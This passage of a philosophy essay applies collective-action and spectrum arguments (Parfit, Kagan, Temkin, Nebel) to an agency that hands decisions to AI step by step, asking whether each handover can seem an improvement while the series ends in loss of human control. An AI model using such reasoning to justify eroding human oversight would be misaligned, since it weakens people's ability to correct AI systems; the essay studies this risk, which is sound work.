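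Nefsky's earlier work suggests the objection that someone could show the same concern by singing about the virtues of donating rice. Hormio replies that a song may be enough for a week or two, but not for someone who sings every week and never gives any rice. Her argument gives a reason only to people who already care about the outcome, and other reasons can outweigh it. It still suits institutions well, because a ministry that buys one AI system after another has a record that people can judge even when each purchase looks trivial.

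### From one chooser to many

Suppose the 1,000 classes of decision belong to 1,000 separate offices instead of a single agency. Each office gains 1 unit by handing over its own class. The loss of 2,000 units builds up evenly with the handovers, and all the offices share it equally. Each handover therefore causes a loss of 2 units, of which the office that makes it bears only 0.002. That office ends up 0.998 units better off than if it had kept its class, whatever the others do. If all 1,000 offices delegate for this reason, each gains 1 unit and loses 2, so all are worse off than if none had delegated.

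Game theorists call this a many-person prisoner's dilemma. Parfit describes fishermen on a lake who each catch more if they don't limit their fishing, and who regard the loss to each of the others as too trivial to matter. After a few seasons they can't feed their children. He thinks they would have avoided this if they had cared enough about one another and added up the trivial losses. An office that added up everyone's losses would likewise find a total of 2 units, against its own gain of 1. It could do this without believing in imperceptible harms or accepting a theory of groups, but it would need some idea of how the loss builds up.

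The self-torturer can resolve to stop at 50 and keep to it, but none of these offices can decide where the total will stop, and all of them may be acting rationally. Spiekermann observes that a person whose own choices lead to what is worst for him has a reason to correct his preferences, but that this reasoning does not carry over easily when many people harm someone else. The offices need an agreement or an authority that can bind them. Parfit adds that helping to secure a binding rule often burdens each person more than it benefits them. Well-organised democracies can often secure one by a vote, but nations have no government above them.

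The self-torturer who stops gives up only his weekly payment, while a firm that refuses to delegate decisions to AI may also lose customers to competitors that do. If those competitors then use AI to make the same decisions for the same customers, the firm's refusal has not kept any of those decisions with humans. Nefsky mentions Bernard Williams's example of George, a chemist offered a job in weapons research that somebody else will certainly take if he declines. Many people think he still has a reason to decline. Nefsky treats this as a separate problem, about taking part in a harm that will happen anyway, and allows that other moral considerations may be needed to solve it.

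The argument that others would delegate decisions to AI anyway is weaker for a public office than for a firm. If a town keeps its planning decisions with its own staff, no rival can hand them to AI instead. Parfit's rule about the smallest group would even excuse a firm that delegated only because a competitor had done so first. But in a market where all the firms watch one another, it may be impossible to tell which firm followed which.

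The people who gain may also be different from those who lose. The fishermen ruin their own lake, so each would benefit from an enforced limit on catches, whereas the Harmless Torturers lose nothing by carrying on. Firms that delegate decisions to AI can be in either position or somewhere in between. Their owners may keep most of the savings while employees and the public lose their say. Such owners would have no selfish reason to accept a limit, even one that prevented a much greater loss to everyone else. The public would also find it hard to hold anyone responsible, because a citizen who has lost a little influence to each of a thousand offices has no serious complaint against any one of them. Parfit thought that ordinary morality works best in small communities, where a person who does great harm usually leaves somebody with a complaint against him.

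Individual users are often closer to the self-torturer, since many of the decisions they hand over concern their own lives. Some users have no choice. Hormio points out that people can't choose public transport where none exists, and someone who applies for a benefit can't choose a human caseworker if the office no longer employs any.

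## Whether each step carries a share of the expected harm

An official deciding on a handover usually can't know how it will affect people's influence. But anyone who can estimate the odds of harm can weigh that risk against the handover's gain of 1 unit. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argued that weighing risk against gain in this way is all people need to do when many of them cause harm together and none of them seems to make a difference.

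### The butcher's crates

Kagan's main example is a shopper who is about to buy a factory-farmed chicken. He assumes that a chicken's suffering on the farm outweighs the shopper's pleasure in eating it. The chickens on the counter are already dead, though, and the butcher orders another crate of 25 only after he has sold 25. So 24 of every 25 purchases change nothing, and the other one causes 25 more chickens to suffer.

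A shopper who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the next order of 25. The expected harm is 25 × 1/25, or the suffering of one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered a new chicken for every customer. The shopper doesn't need to know the size of the crate, because if the butcher orders T chickens after every T sales, the expected harm is T × 1/T, which is always one chicken.

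Kagan calls the purchase that sets off the order the triggering act. In a series of handovers, the triggering step is the only one that sets off a large harm. Suppose n acts together do good worth g and harm worth B, where B is larger than g. If people can't tell which act will be the trigger, each person should expect to do g/n of good and B/n of harm. Each act is then a bad bet, even though it will probably turn out well. The agency's 1,000 handovers together gain 1,000 units and lose 2,000, so each handover gains 1 unit and has an expected loss of 2.

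The expected harm equals B divided by n here only because the shopper is ignorant, and it would change if he learned more. The calculation therefore differs from the accounting error that Parfit criticised, which gives each member of a group an equal share of the blame. Kagan rejects that method too, because a person's share of a total doesn't show what difference he made.

Kagan then corrects his example. Whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total, not the shopper's place in the queue. If 67 people buy chickens, the butcher orders two crates, as he would have done for 66. None of the 67 makes a difference, not even the fiftieth, because the next customer would have triggered the order instead. If exactly 50 people buy, each makes a difference. A shopper who can't predict the total still has a 1 in 25 chance that it will be a multiple of 25, so the expected harm stays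 the same. But Kagan accepts that someone who knew for certain that 66 others were buying would do no harm by becoming the sixty-seventh.

Refusing handover 313 helps only if the agency ends up making fewer handovers than it otherwise would have, so it achieves nothing if officials delegate something else instead.

### The sum rule

Kagan's reasoning works only if some act does harm. If the value of each stage is a single number, at least one of the agency's 1,000 steps must do harm, because the changes in value add up to −1,000. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, quotes the philosopher Allan Gibbard's 1971 version of this argument, which is about people who use more than their share of gas when supplies are short. If their cheating is calamitous in total, at least one act of cheating, added to those before it, must have made things worse.

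The rule also holds for expected values, so people can use it without knowing which step triggers disempowerment. Let p(k) be the probability that step k is the trigger. The expected change at that step is 1 − 2,000 × p(k). If disempowerment is certain by stage 1,000, the probabilities add up to 1, and the expected changes add up to −1,000 however the risk is spread. New information can shift the expected harm from some steps to others, but can't eliminate it as long as catastrophe at stage 1,000 remains certain.

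### Three ways to spread the risk

Suppose first that the trigger is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 steps. Each step then has a 0.1% chance of causing a loss of 2,000 units, so its expected loss is 2 against a gain of 1. An agency that plans to stop at stage 100 should expect to gain 100 units and lose 200, so its best plan is not to start. Officials looking back on all 1,000 handovers will find that 999 did no harm, but each of the 1,000 was a mistake given what anyone knew at the time.

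Now suppose the agency knows that the first 500 handovers are safe and that the trigger is equally likely to be any step from 501 to 1,000. The first 500 steps carry no expected loss, while each later step has a 0.2% chance of being the trigger and an expected loss of 4. An agency that stops at stage 500 keeps 500 units. One that carries on to the end gains another 500 and loses 2,000, which leaves it at −1,000 as before. The expected loss still averages 2 per step, but no individual step has an expected loss of 2.

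With slack, an agency should sometimes stop partway even if completing the whole series would leave it better off than never starting. If disempowerment meant a loss of only 800 units, delegating everything would bring a net gain of 200. But each of the last 500 steps would have an expected loss of 1.6 units against a gain of 1, so the agency would do better to stop halfway, with a gain of 500 units.

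The agency may also learn as it goes. Suppose again that the trigger is equally likely to be at any of the 1,000 steps, and that everybody would notice a crossing at once. After k safe steps, the trigger must be at one of the remaining 1,000 − k steps, so the risk of the next step is 1/(1,000 − k). If nobody would notice a crossing, the agency learns nothing from its record, and the chance that it has already crossed the trigger after k steps is k/1,000.

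| Handovers made | Risk of the next one, if a crossing would have shown | Expected loss from the next one | Chance of having crossed already, if a crossing would not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2 units | 0% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 4 units | 50% |
| 900 | 1% | 20 units | 90% |
| 999 | 100% | 2,000 units | 99.9% |

A run of visible successes thus makes the next step more dangerous. Each safe handover rules out one place where the trigger might have been, so officials who cite 900 of them as a reason for the next one are treating evidence of greater risk as evidence of safety.

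If the agency cannot tell when it has crossed the threshold, each handover has the same expected loss of 2 units, because the chance that it is the trigger remains 0.1%. After 500 handovers, the agency's accounts show a gain of 500 units, but there is an even chance that it has already lost 2,000, so its expected net loss is 500 units.

Kagan notes that in some cases each act may carry its own fixed chance of doing harm, whatever other people do. A good record can then be reassuring. Suppose officials think it equally likely that every handover carries an independent 1% risk of disempowerment and that none carries any risk. The first handover then has an expected loss of 10 units. If 500 handovers pass safely, and disempowerment would have been noticed, the dangerous hypothesis becomes very unlikely and the expected loss from the next handover falls to about 0.13 units. It would then be reasonable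 to continue. Before relying on their record, officials therefore need to ask whether the danger comes from each handover separately or from their accumulation, as most accounts of gradual disempowerment hold.

### Whether slack makes a single step harmless

Budolfson argues that not knowing which act is the trigger doesn't make every act equally likely to be the trigger. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. If we average the 5,000 extra shirts over the purchases needed to trigger them, each customer seems to cause about one more shirt. But a customer who knows Richard's figures can be almost certain that sales won't reach exactly 18,001, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero.

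Budolfson thinks real supply chains are like this. Shops sell out-of-date meat to dog food makers, and ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as they can afford whatever the price of beef. These buffers absorb small changes in demand. In his view, the chance of triggering something depends less on how many people take part than on how far the likely total is from the nearest trigger. For the same reason, one vote has almost no chance of deciding an election when one candidate is known to be well ahead. Nefsky relies on Budolfson's argument in her survey of the debate, according to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020).

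The objection is right as a point about logic, as the agency with 500 safe steps illustrates. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, accepts that reasoning alone can't show that each act carries the average harm, because the odds depend on the evidence. But he replies that buffers only move the triggers further apart, and a shopper who knows that a buffer exists still doesn't know where the next trigger is. Even experts on the meat industry couldn't locate it, since small losses this year may lead some ranchers to raise fewer cattle in later years. Triggers that are further apart also usually have larger effects. Richard's customers can ignore the risk only because Budolfson tells them both Richard's sales figures and his printing rule.

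Officials who delegate decisions to AI know far less than Richard's customers about where the trigger lies, because they have no long record of agencies that became disempowered. But they can act on the slack without being certain of it. Suppose they are 90% sure that the first 500 steps are safe, and otherwise think the trigger is equally likely to be at any step. Each of the first 500 steps then has an expected loss of 0.2 units, well below the gain of 1. With the same gains and losses, the early steps would be worth taking as long as the officials were more than 50% sure of the slack.

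A more important difference between the agency and Richard's shop is that his sales hover around 15,000 and can stay below 18,001 for ever, while the number of delegated decisions rises with every handover. An agency that keeps delegating will use up any fixed amount of slack. Kagan's correction applies here too. The first 500 handovers add no expected harm if the agency can stop at 500. If it is going to end up with 700 anyway, refusing any one of them, even an early one, would leave it with 699 and reduce the expected harm by 4 units. An early handover is therefore safe only if somebody will be able and willing to refuse a later one.

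### Cases with no obvious trigger

Expected harm is no guide if a given act has no chance of doing harm. Parfit's Harmless Torturers seem to be in this position. Kagan doesn't adopt Parfit's answer, because he finds it hard to believe that pain can get worse without feeling worse. He argues instead that the case is impossible. Like Arntzenius and McCarthy in their reply about the self-torturer, he relies on the victim's reports. The reports must change at least slightly somewhere between the first turn of the switch and the last. Since they describe how the victim feels, at least one turn must change how he feels.

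Kagan concludes that every case of this kind contains triggers, either a few large ones or many small ones, and that reasoning about expected harm applies to all of them.

Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, maintains that some acts have no chance of making a difference. Barnett, in *No Free Lunch*, sets out Nefsky's two objections to Kagan. If Kagan's point is just that the pain can't stay the same at every step and still end up worse, he is treating a sorites argument as a simple proof that vague boundaries don't exist. If he relies on the victim's answers, he has to show that they track sensations perfectly. Hedden suggests that they may not, because tissue damage the victim can't feel might affect them. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, judges that Nefsky has found serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but has not shown that its conclusion is false.

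Asking people how they feel would not settle the matter for the agency, because influence is not a sensation. Another of Nefsky's examples, which Hedden discusses, is closer to the agency's case. Two poor communities have an equal claim to clean water, and a fair division gives each about half. Giving one community a few more drops does not seem to make the division less fair. Similarly, delegating one more class of permits to AI may not seem to make an agency less answerable to the public.

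Hedden replies that "exactly as fair as" is transitive, as is every comparison of the form "exactly as F as". If each division were exactly as fair as the next, an equal division would be exactly as fair as one that gave everything to one side. So some of the drops must affect how fair the division is. He doesn't think this lets us dismiss the sorites paradox, since there may still be no single drop that turns a fair division into an unfair one. The same argument implies that some of the agency's handovers must change how much control the public has, even if no single handover ends it. He admits that the dispute about transitivity is hard to settle.

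Barnett imagines 10,000 thirsty travellers on a staircase, with one traveller and one canteen on each step. The canteen on the first step holds one drop, the next holds two, and so on up to a full pint. The traveller at the bottom suggests that she go to the top and everyone else move down a step. If one drop never makes a difference, nobody suffers more and she suffers much less, so the total suffering falls. But there is still one traveller on each step, and they all feel thirst in the same way, so the total can't have changed. Barnett concludes that a single drop can make a difference. His argument does not depend on anyone's reports or on a series of cases that runs from pain to no pain.

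The same argument works for delegation. Suppose a government is planning 1,001 identical agencies, one for each stage from 0 to 1,000. An official proposes to move every agency up one stage, except the one planned for stage 1,000, which would move to stage 0. If one more handover never reduces the public's influence, this change gives one group of citizens control of their agency and takes no influence from the others. Yet the new plan also has one agency at each stage, so the public has no more influence overall than before. Some of the extra handovers must therefore have reduced somebody's influence.

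Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson (2021), in *The Significance of Tiny Contributions*, resist Barnett's argument by suggesting that the travellers who move down might suffer more as a group, although none of them suffers more individually. They compare this to two people who come to understand a university better between them because one has swapped one piece of knowledge for another, although neither understands it better than before. This reply is more convincing for political influence than for thirst, since a public might lose its influence over an agency without any citizen losing a vote or a right of appeal. The handovers would still be harmful in that case, because the public would have lost that influence.

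Carlson and his colleagues then rule this out with a two-person case. Suppose that 100 drops is the smallest change that ever affects anyone's thirst, and that Dee and Ed have 500 drops each. If Dee's share rises to 600 and Ed's falls to 401, Dee suffers less, and Ed suffers no more because he has lost only 99 drops. If both shares then change to 501, Ed has gained 100 drops and suffers less, while Dee has lost only 99 and suffers no more. Each change reduced the total suffering, so Dee and Ed together must suffer less than at the start. But each has gained just one drop, which was supposed to make no difference. Carlson and his colleagues show that the argument still works if the 100-drop threshold is vague.

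They also note that if equal suffering is transitive, any range of drops that reduces a person's thirst must contain at least one drop that reduces it. For the agency, this means that if the public has less influence at stage 600 than at stage 500, at least one of the hundred handovers in between reduced it. These arguments make it very hard to believe that a large loss of influence could consist entirely of steps that don't reduce influence. They do not show that every step reduces it, or that the losses are equal.

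Kagan's claim that expected harm covers every case has an exception. Hedden imagines infinitely many people, each with a switch. Everyone goes to heaven if only finitely many of them flip their switches, and to hell otherwise. No single flip can turn a finite number into an infinite one, so nobody's flip has any chance of doing harm. This case is remote from delegation to AI, since no agency has infinitely many decisions to hand over.

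### A calculation that needs no trigger

Hedden also offers an argument that does not depend on where the harm occurs. Suppose that 1,000 offices decide separately whether to delegate, and that together they gain and lose what the agency would. One official thinks the number of other offices that will delegate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999. If she refuses, every total from 0 to 999 is equally likely. If she delegates, every total from 1 to 1,000 is equally likely. Each total from 1 to 999 has the same probability either way, so delegating only replaces a 1 in 1,000 chance of stage 0 with a 1 in 1,000 chance of stage 1,000. Stage 1,000 is worse than stage 0 by 1,000 units, so she should expect delegating to make the outcome 1 unit worse overall.

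She needs to know only that the last stage is worse than the first. The harm could come from one trigger or build up gradually. Hedden shows that, on one theory of rational choice, she should refuse even if nobody can rank neighbouring stages against each other.

The argument's weakness is its assumption that every total is equally likely. If an official knew exactly how many others would delegate, the outcomes would no longer cancel, and Hedden says the verdict in less extreme cases depends on the details. Offices facing the same budget cuts and software vendors will probably make similar choices, so an official who sees most of them delegating should expect a high total. Her refusal then matters only if the trigger might also be that high.

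### When a handover carries the risk of catastrophe

A handover adds to the risk of catastrophe if the total might otherwise have stayed below the level that causes it. It adds no risk if the agency knows it has room for more handovers and can stop before reaching that level, if the agency has already passed that level, or if other people are certain to bring about the catastrophe whatever one official does. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that in this last case it is sensible to stop cooperating, and the fault lies with the others. But 999 other handovers excuse the thousandth only if they would cause the catastrophe by themselves, and an official who is unsure whether they would can't rely on that excuse.

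Which decisions the agency delegates matters as well as how many. Suppose that 900 of its 1,000 classes are routine and don't affect who controls its goals, while the trigger is equally likely to be any of the other 100. The routine handovers carry no expected loss, and each of the others has an expected loss of 20 units. The agency could delegate all the routine work and keep the 900 units without running the risk. An official who used the average of 2 units would wrongly refuse to delegate the parking permits and would badly underestimate the danger of letting AI decide which laws the agency enforces first.

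If influence drains away evenly, each step causes a loss of 2 units rather than a small chance of a huge loss. As *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) points out, many small harms and a few large ones come to much the same in expectation. But someone inspecting the agency at stage 500 would find half the public's influence gone if the loss was even, and might find nothing wrong if there was a trigger ahead.

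All these figures hold only if delegating everything is certain to end in disempowerment. If the chance is only 10% and the risk falls equally on all 1,000 steps, the expected loss from each step is 0.2 units, so by the same reasoning the agency should delegate everything. It should refuse only if the chance is above 50%, or above 5% if the loss from disempowerment would be 20,000 units instead of 2,000. At the 50% threshold, each step carries a risk of 1 in 2,000. No official could measure a risk that small from experience with a single handover, so the estimate for one step has to come from a judgment about where the whole series leads. People who disagree about that will also disagree about the parking permits, unless they agree that the permits are among the safe steps.

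## Whether every step can be an improvement and the whole a loss

The sum rule guarantees a harmful step only if each stage of delegation has a value that a single number can express. Some philosophers deny that stages have such values. They think every step in a series can make things better, all things considered, even though the end is worse than the start. If they are right, the agency's officials could be correct about all 1,000 handovers and still arrive at a catastrophe. The mistake would then lie in premise 4, that a series with no step for the worse can't end worse than it began.

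### From a year of agony to a mild pain

The case for this view rests on spectrum arguments, which link two very different outcomes by a chain of small changes that all seem to go in the same direction. In an example from Rachels (1998), outcome A is one year of excruciating agony, B is 100 years of slightly less intense pain, and C is 10,000 years of pain slightly milder than B's. The duration keeps growing a hundredfold until Z, which is 10<sup>50</sup> years of mild pain. B seems worse than A because the hundredfold increase in duration outweighs the slight drop in intensity, and the same goes for every later pair. If "worse than" is transitive, Z is worse than A. Rachels thinks Z is better than A, and concludes that "worse than" is not transitive. The same series in reverse starts with mild pain and improves at every step, but ends with a year of agony.

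The philosopher Larry Temkin published a similar case in 1996, which starts with two years of torture and ends with a very long life with a sore hangnail. Carlson's *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* sets out the three claims behind both cases. The first is that a pain is worse than a slightly more intense one if it lasts much longer. The second is that pains range in small steps from extreme to very mild. The third is that a very mild discomfort, however long it lasts, is better than extreme pain for a significant time.

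Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve objected that the steps might keep shrinking, like the gaps in Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise, so that the series never reaches the mild pain. Carlson replies that one can make every step the same size. The objection would not help the agency anyway, because the agency reaches the end in exactly 1,000 steps.

Rachels explains the failure of transitivity by saying that pains of enormously different intensity differ in kind. Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, contrasts two views of value. On the internal aspects view, how good an outcome is depends only on its own features, while on the essentially comparative view it can also depend on what the outcome is compared with. On the second view, speed might settle the comparison between stages 312 and 313, while public control settles the one between stages 0 and 1,000. Temkin does not conclude that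 transitivity is false, and Pummer, in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity* (2018), quotes him as equally reluctant to give up transitivity and the judgments that conflict with it. But Temkin thinks that trying to keep transitivity while giving up little or nothing else is "a fool's quest".

The argument that every step is an improvement is weaker in the agency's case than in Rachels's. Rachels can make the pain last long enough to outweigh the drop in intensity, but each handover brings the agency only 1 unit. Anyone who thinks that all 1,000 handovers are improvements has to show that this unit outweighs the loss of influence every time.

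### Six arrangements and a cut-off of 5 points

People can make choices like these without any theory of value. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1969) reported that people's preferences form predictable cycles under certain conditions. One rule that produces these cycles is to ignore the most important feature when two options hardly differ in it, and choose by another feature instead.

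Suppose the agency scores six arrangements for accuracy and for human control. Each arrangement after the first scores 1 point higher on accuracy and 1 point lower on control than the one before it. The officials care more about control, but they know their scores are rough. When they compare two arrangements, they choose the one with more control only if it leads by at least 5 points on control, and otherwise choose the more accurate one.

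| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human control | Compared with the one before | Compared with arrangement 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 60 | – | – |
| 2 | 91 | 59 | wins | wins |
| 3 | 92 | 58 | wins | wins |
| 4 | 93 | 57 | wins | wins |
| 5 | 94 | 56 | wins | wins |
| 6 | 95 | 55 | wins | loses |

An agency that compares each proposal only with its current arrangement will move from arrangement 1 to arrangement 6 by unanimous votes. If asked to choose between 1 and 6, the same officials would choose 1. They prefer the more automated arrangement in 14 of the 15 possible pairs, and the one exception is the pair that the agency never compares on its way from 1 to 6.

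Under the rule, a point of control is worth nothing until the gap reaches 5 points, and after that it is worth more than any amount of accuracy. Any fixed exchange rate between the two would remove the cycle, because the whole series could not be a loss if every step were a gain. If a point of control is worth 0.8 points of accuracy, each step gains 0.2 points and arrangement 6 is best, whereas at 1.2 points each step loses 0.2 and the agency should stay at arrangement 1.

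The agency could also keep the rule but compare every proposal with arrangement 1. It would then stop at arrangement 5. This works only if nobody updates the baseline, since an agency that reset it to arrangement 5 could give up another 4 points before the rule stopped it.

In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic replaced user approval of its coding agent's actions with AI review as the default on several subscription plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, AI review caught more dangerous commands than manual review in the company's tests.

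That comparison measures how well each kind of review catches dangerous commands. It doesn't measure how well users understand what the agent is doing, or whether they would have stopped a command that was safe but not what they wanted. The change may still be an improvement, since users who approve commands without reading them have little control to lose, and they can change the default. But a company could report a similar gain at each of the next five steps, and none of those reports would show how much control users had lost since the start.

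### Similarity as the source of the intuitions

Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, use rules like this one to explain why spectrum arguments seem convincing. In the procedure they describe, people first check whether one option is better in every respect. If neither is, they look for one respect in which the options are similar and another in which they differ, and decide by the second. If that fails too, they use some other method, such as weighing one respect against the other. Tversky's experiments included choices between gambles and between applicants rated on intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Neighbouring options were similar in the most important respect, so people ignored it. When they compared the two ends of the series, they decided by that respect.

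On this account, a person who accepts $10,000 for a slight increase in pain never asks whether the money is worth the pain. Because the two levels of pain are similar, the person compares only the sums of money, which differ clearly. Likewise, an official who approves a handover because it is faster and "control stays much the same" hasn't asked whether the extra speed is worth the small loss of control.

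Voorhoeve and Binmore don't dismiss this way of choosing as irrational, because it saves effort and rarely causes trouble, since few situations are set up to exploit it. It is a mistake in a series like the self-torturer's if a better method is available without too much effort. Delegation can take the same form without anyone intending it, because suppliers release products in small upgrades and agencies approve budgets one year at a time.

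They also think Quinn misdescribes the standard theory of rational choice, which would tell someone with cyclic preferences to reconsider them rather than keep turning the dial. Like Arntzenius and McCarthy, they use averaged reports of pain to argue that some neighbouring settings must feel different, and they add that the reports may depend on which setting came before. Suppose a woman reports "great pain" 51% of the time when she jumps straight from 0 to setting 750, and 49% of the time when she jumps straight from 0 to 751. Otherwise she reports "very great pain". If she instead moves back and forth between 750 and 751, she may report each level of pain exactly half the time at both. Comparing neighbouring settings only with each other can hide a difference that appears when she reaches each from further away.

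Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest that she put a price on each setting instead. She asks how much money would make staying at 0 as attractive as moving to a given setting. She takes the settings in a jumbled order so that similar ones never follow each other. If she would need $60,000 to give up setting 11, but would pay up to $50,000 to avoid setting 749, then 11 is better. Prices are numbers, so the resulting order is transitive. She can check the order by repeating the exercise from setting 1,000, and where the answers differ she has to decide which she trusts more.

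An agency could price its stages in the same way. But the method can't refute Temkin, because prices set against a single baseline are always transitive. If he is right that different considerations are relevant to different comparisons, the prices may change with the baseline, and he wouldn't consider that an error.

Voorhoeve (2007), in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample*, extends the explanation to Rachels and Temkin's own case. The explanation's drawback is that it makes a great many confident judgments about neighbouring outcomes suspect. Most of Tversky's participants accepted this, and thought they had made a mistake somewhere when they learned that their choices formed a cycle. But *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), which re-examines Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, concludes that there is still no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences.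 The six arrangements show what the rule would do, but it is less certain how often people follow it.

### Contradictions that remain without transitivity

Giving up transitivity may not solve the problem. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, Nebel (2018) constructs a series that mixes pleasure and pain. It begins with about 100 million years of mild pleasure and one year of agony. At each step the pleasure becomes slightly more intense but lasts half as long, and the pain becomes slightly milder but lasts twice as long. The series ends with three years of ecstasy and about 34 million years of mild pain.

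Each outcome in the sequence seems worse than the one before, yet people who share Rachels's and Temkin's intuitions should judge the first outcome bad and the last one good. Nebel adds the principle that anything worse than something bad is itself bad. Since the first outcome is bad and the second is worse, the second is bad too. Repeating this reasoning along the sequence implies that the last outcome is bad, which contradicts the judgment that it is good. The argument does not assume that "worse than" is transitive.

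The same reasoning applies to the agency. Stage 0 is acceptable. Suppose that anything better than an acceptable stage is also acceptable. If each handover is an improvement, then stage 1 is acceptable, and so is every later stage up to stage 1,000, which was assumed to be a catastrophe. So someone who gives up premise 4 to say that every step is an improvement still faces a contradiction.

Temkin would deny Nebel's principle. He imagines a series of heads, each with much more hair than the one before but a slightly wider bald patch. Each seems hairier than its predecessor, but the final one is bald. Nebel answers that whatever makes one head hairier than another should also count towards whether it is hairy. Temkin's view would also be hard for an official to defend. The official would have to say that stage 1,000 is unacceptable however efficient it is, because the public has no say, even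 though at every step a unit of efficiency outweighed the loss of some of the public's say.

Nebel's defence also has a drawback. It implies that either some step in his series is not a change for the worse or the last outcome is not better than the first, and he is not certain which. He suggests only tentatively that the series is a sorites in disguise.

Pummer also reaches a contradiction without transitivity, by comparing every pain with the same two years of torture instead of with its neighbour. Three years of torture are worse than two. If some period of pain at one intensity is worse than the two years of torture, then a much longer period of slightly milder pain should also be worse than those two years. Repeating this step down to the mildest pain implies that enough years with a hangnail are worse than two years of torture. Anyone who thinks that extra duration can outweigh a slight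 drop in intensity has little reason to reject this step. Pummer concludes that spectrum arguments give at most a weak reason to reject transitivity.

A defender of transitivity still has to accept one of three claims that are hard to believe. The first is that, beyond some point, making a pain last longer hardly makes it worse. The second is that a slight difference in intensity can outweigh any difference in duration. Pummer calls both of these hypersensitivity, because either way a slight change in intensity matters more than an enormous change in duration. The third is that enough hangnail pain is worse than torture.

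When the trade-off is between efficiency and control, it is plausible that further gains in speed eventually add almost nothing, which is hard to believe of another million years of pain. Cutting the wait for a permit from a month to a day helps people a lot, but cutting it from a second to half a second does not. Real delegation therefore gives less reason to doubt transitivity than Rachels's examples of pain do. In the invented agency, every handover is worth a full unit however many came before it, so only the loss of influence can explain why some step is not an improvement.

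### Neighbours that nobody can rank

Some neighbouring outcomes may be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. The chain of improvements would then break at those points, and transitivity would survive. Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, accept that this blocks the argument but warn that the incommensurability has to be radical. Because the series allows any increase in duration, there must be some slight drop in intensity for which no increase in duration, however large, would make the milder pain definitely worse. They find a similar problem with the proposal that it is merely indeterminate which of two neighbours is better.

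Hájek and Rabinowicz try to explain why such steps still look like improvements. They propose that incommensurability comes in degrees, so one outcome can be "almost better" than another. Unlike "better", "almost better" allows cycles.

Nebel objects that incommensurability can't explain how a series passes from good to bad. If two outcomes are comparable at all, and one is good while the other is not, then the good one is better. By this reasoning, if one of the agency's handovers turned an acceptable stage into an unacceptable one, the new stage would have to be worse than the old one, not just hard to rank against it.

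This objection is weaker if the steps are hard to rank because "better" is vague. Thomas (2022), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, argues that each claim of improvement may be nearly true, meaning true under nearly every reasonable way of making "better" precise. Suppose there are 1,000 such ways, and under each one a different handover accounts for the agency's whole loss. Each handover is then an improvement under 999 of them, but stage 1,000 is worse than stage 0 under all 1,000. Officials could rely on a short chain of these nearly true claims, but not on all 1,000 together.

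Rachels, like Parfit, thought vagueness was irrelevant because the steps of a spectrum argument are supposed to be improvements. Thomas replies by defining a relation between pleasures, which can be adapted to the agency. Stage A "outdoes" stage B if A is more efficient than B and, if people run the agency at B, they also run it at A. If one handover never changes whether people run the agency, each stage outdoes the one before. But stage 1,000 does not outdo stage 0, because people run the agency at stage 0 and not at stage 1,000. Since "outdoes" is transitive by definition, the contradiction must come from the vagueness of "people run the agency".

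Thomas does not claim that vagueness is the right diagnosis of every spectrum argument. Anyone who accepts that diagnosis must say that some of the steps are not definitely improvements, however obvious each one looks.

Handfield (2013), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, suggests that people who can't rank two options may reasonably stick with what they have. An agency that followed this policy would delegate only when the next stage was definitely better. If "better than" is transitive and the agency judges each step correctly, it can never end up worse off than it started. An agency that used the 5-point rule could still end up worse off, because the rule makes every step look like a definite improvement.

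### Money pumps

Cyclic preferences can also lose people money. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a dean who offers an academic three contracts, A, B and C. The academic prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so she pays $20 for each of three exchanges and ends up with her original contract and $60 less.

The agency's six arrangements contain a cycle of this kind. The agency prefers arrangement 3 to 1 and 6 to 3 because each is more accurate, but it prefers 1 to 6 because 1 gives it more control. A contractor could move the agency from 1 to 3 and then to 6, and charge it a fee to go back to 1. An agency that foresaw this would stop at 3, because it prefers staying there to paying the fee and ending up at 1.

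However, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, devised a series of offers that exploits even people who plan ahead. Suppose the agency is at arrangement 6. The contractor first offers to leave it there permanently for a small fee. If the agency refuses, the contractor offers a free move to 3, and if it refuses that too, a free move to 1.

The agency reasons backwards from the last offer. It would accept the move to 1, because it prefers 1 to 6. When the contractor offers 3, the agency is therefore choosing between 3 and 1, and it would take 3. At the start, then, it is choosing between 3 and paying to stay at 6. It pays, although it could have stayed at 6 for free by refusing all three offers.

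This argument works only against agents who follow their preferences at every choice. An agency that resolved to refuse every offer, and did so, would lose nothing. Pummer defends transitivity but doesn't think arguments from exploitation support it. *Better than* (2019) argues that "better than" may contain no cycles even if rational preferences do, so a conclusion about preferences need not settle what is better.

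A money pump also needs a seller who can return the victim to where it started. A contractor can sell arrangement 1 back to the agency only while the agency still has the staff and authority to run it. By stage 1,000 the agency can no longer run arrangement 1, so nobody can sell it back.

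## What theories of vagueness say about when disempowerment begins

The agency's staff are not disempowered at stage 0, but they are at stage 1,000, so nobody can then sell the agency its old arrangement back. Asking which handover disempowered them is not the same as asking which handovers did harm. An official could know exactly how much influence each handover took from the staff and still be unable to say when they became disempowered, just as someone who has counted the grains may be unable to say when they became a heap.

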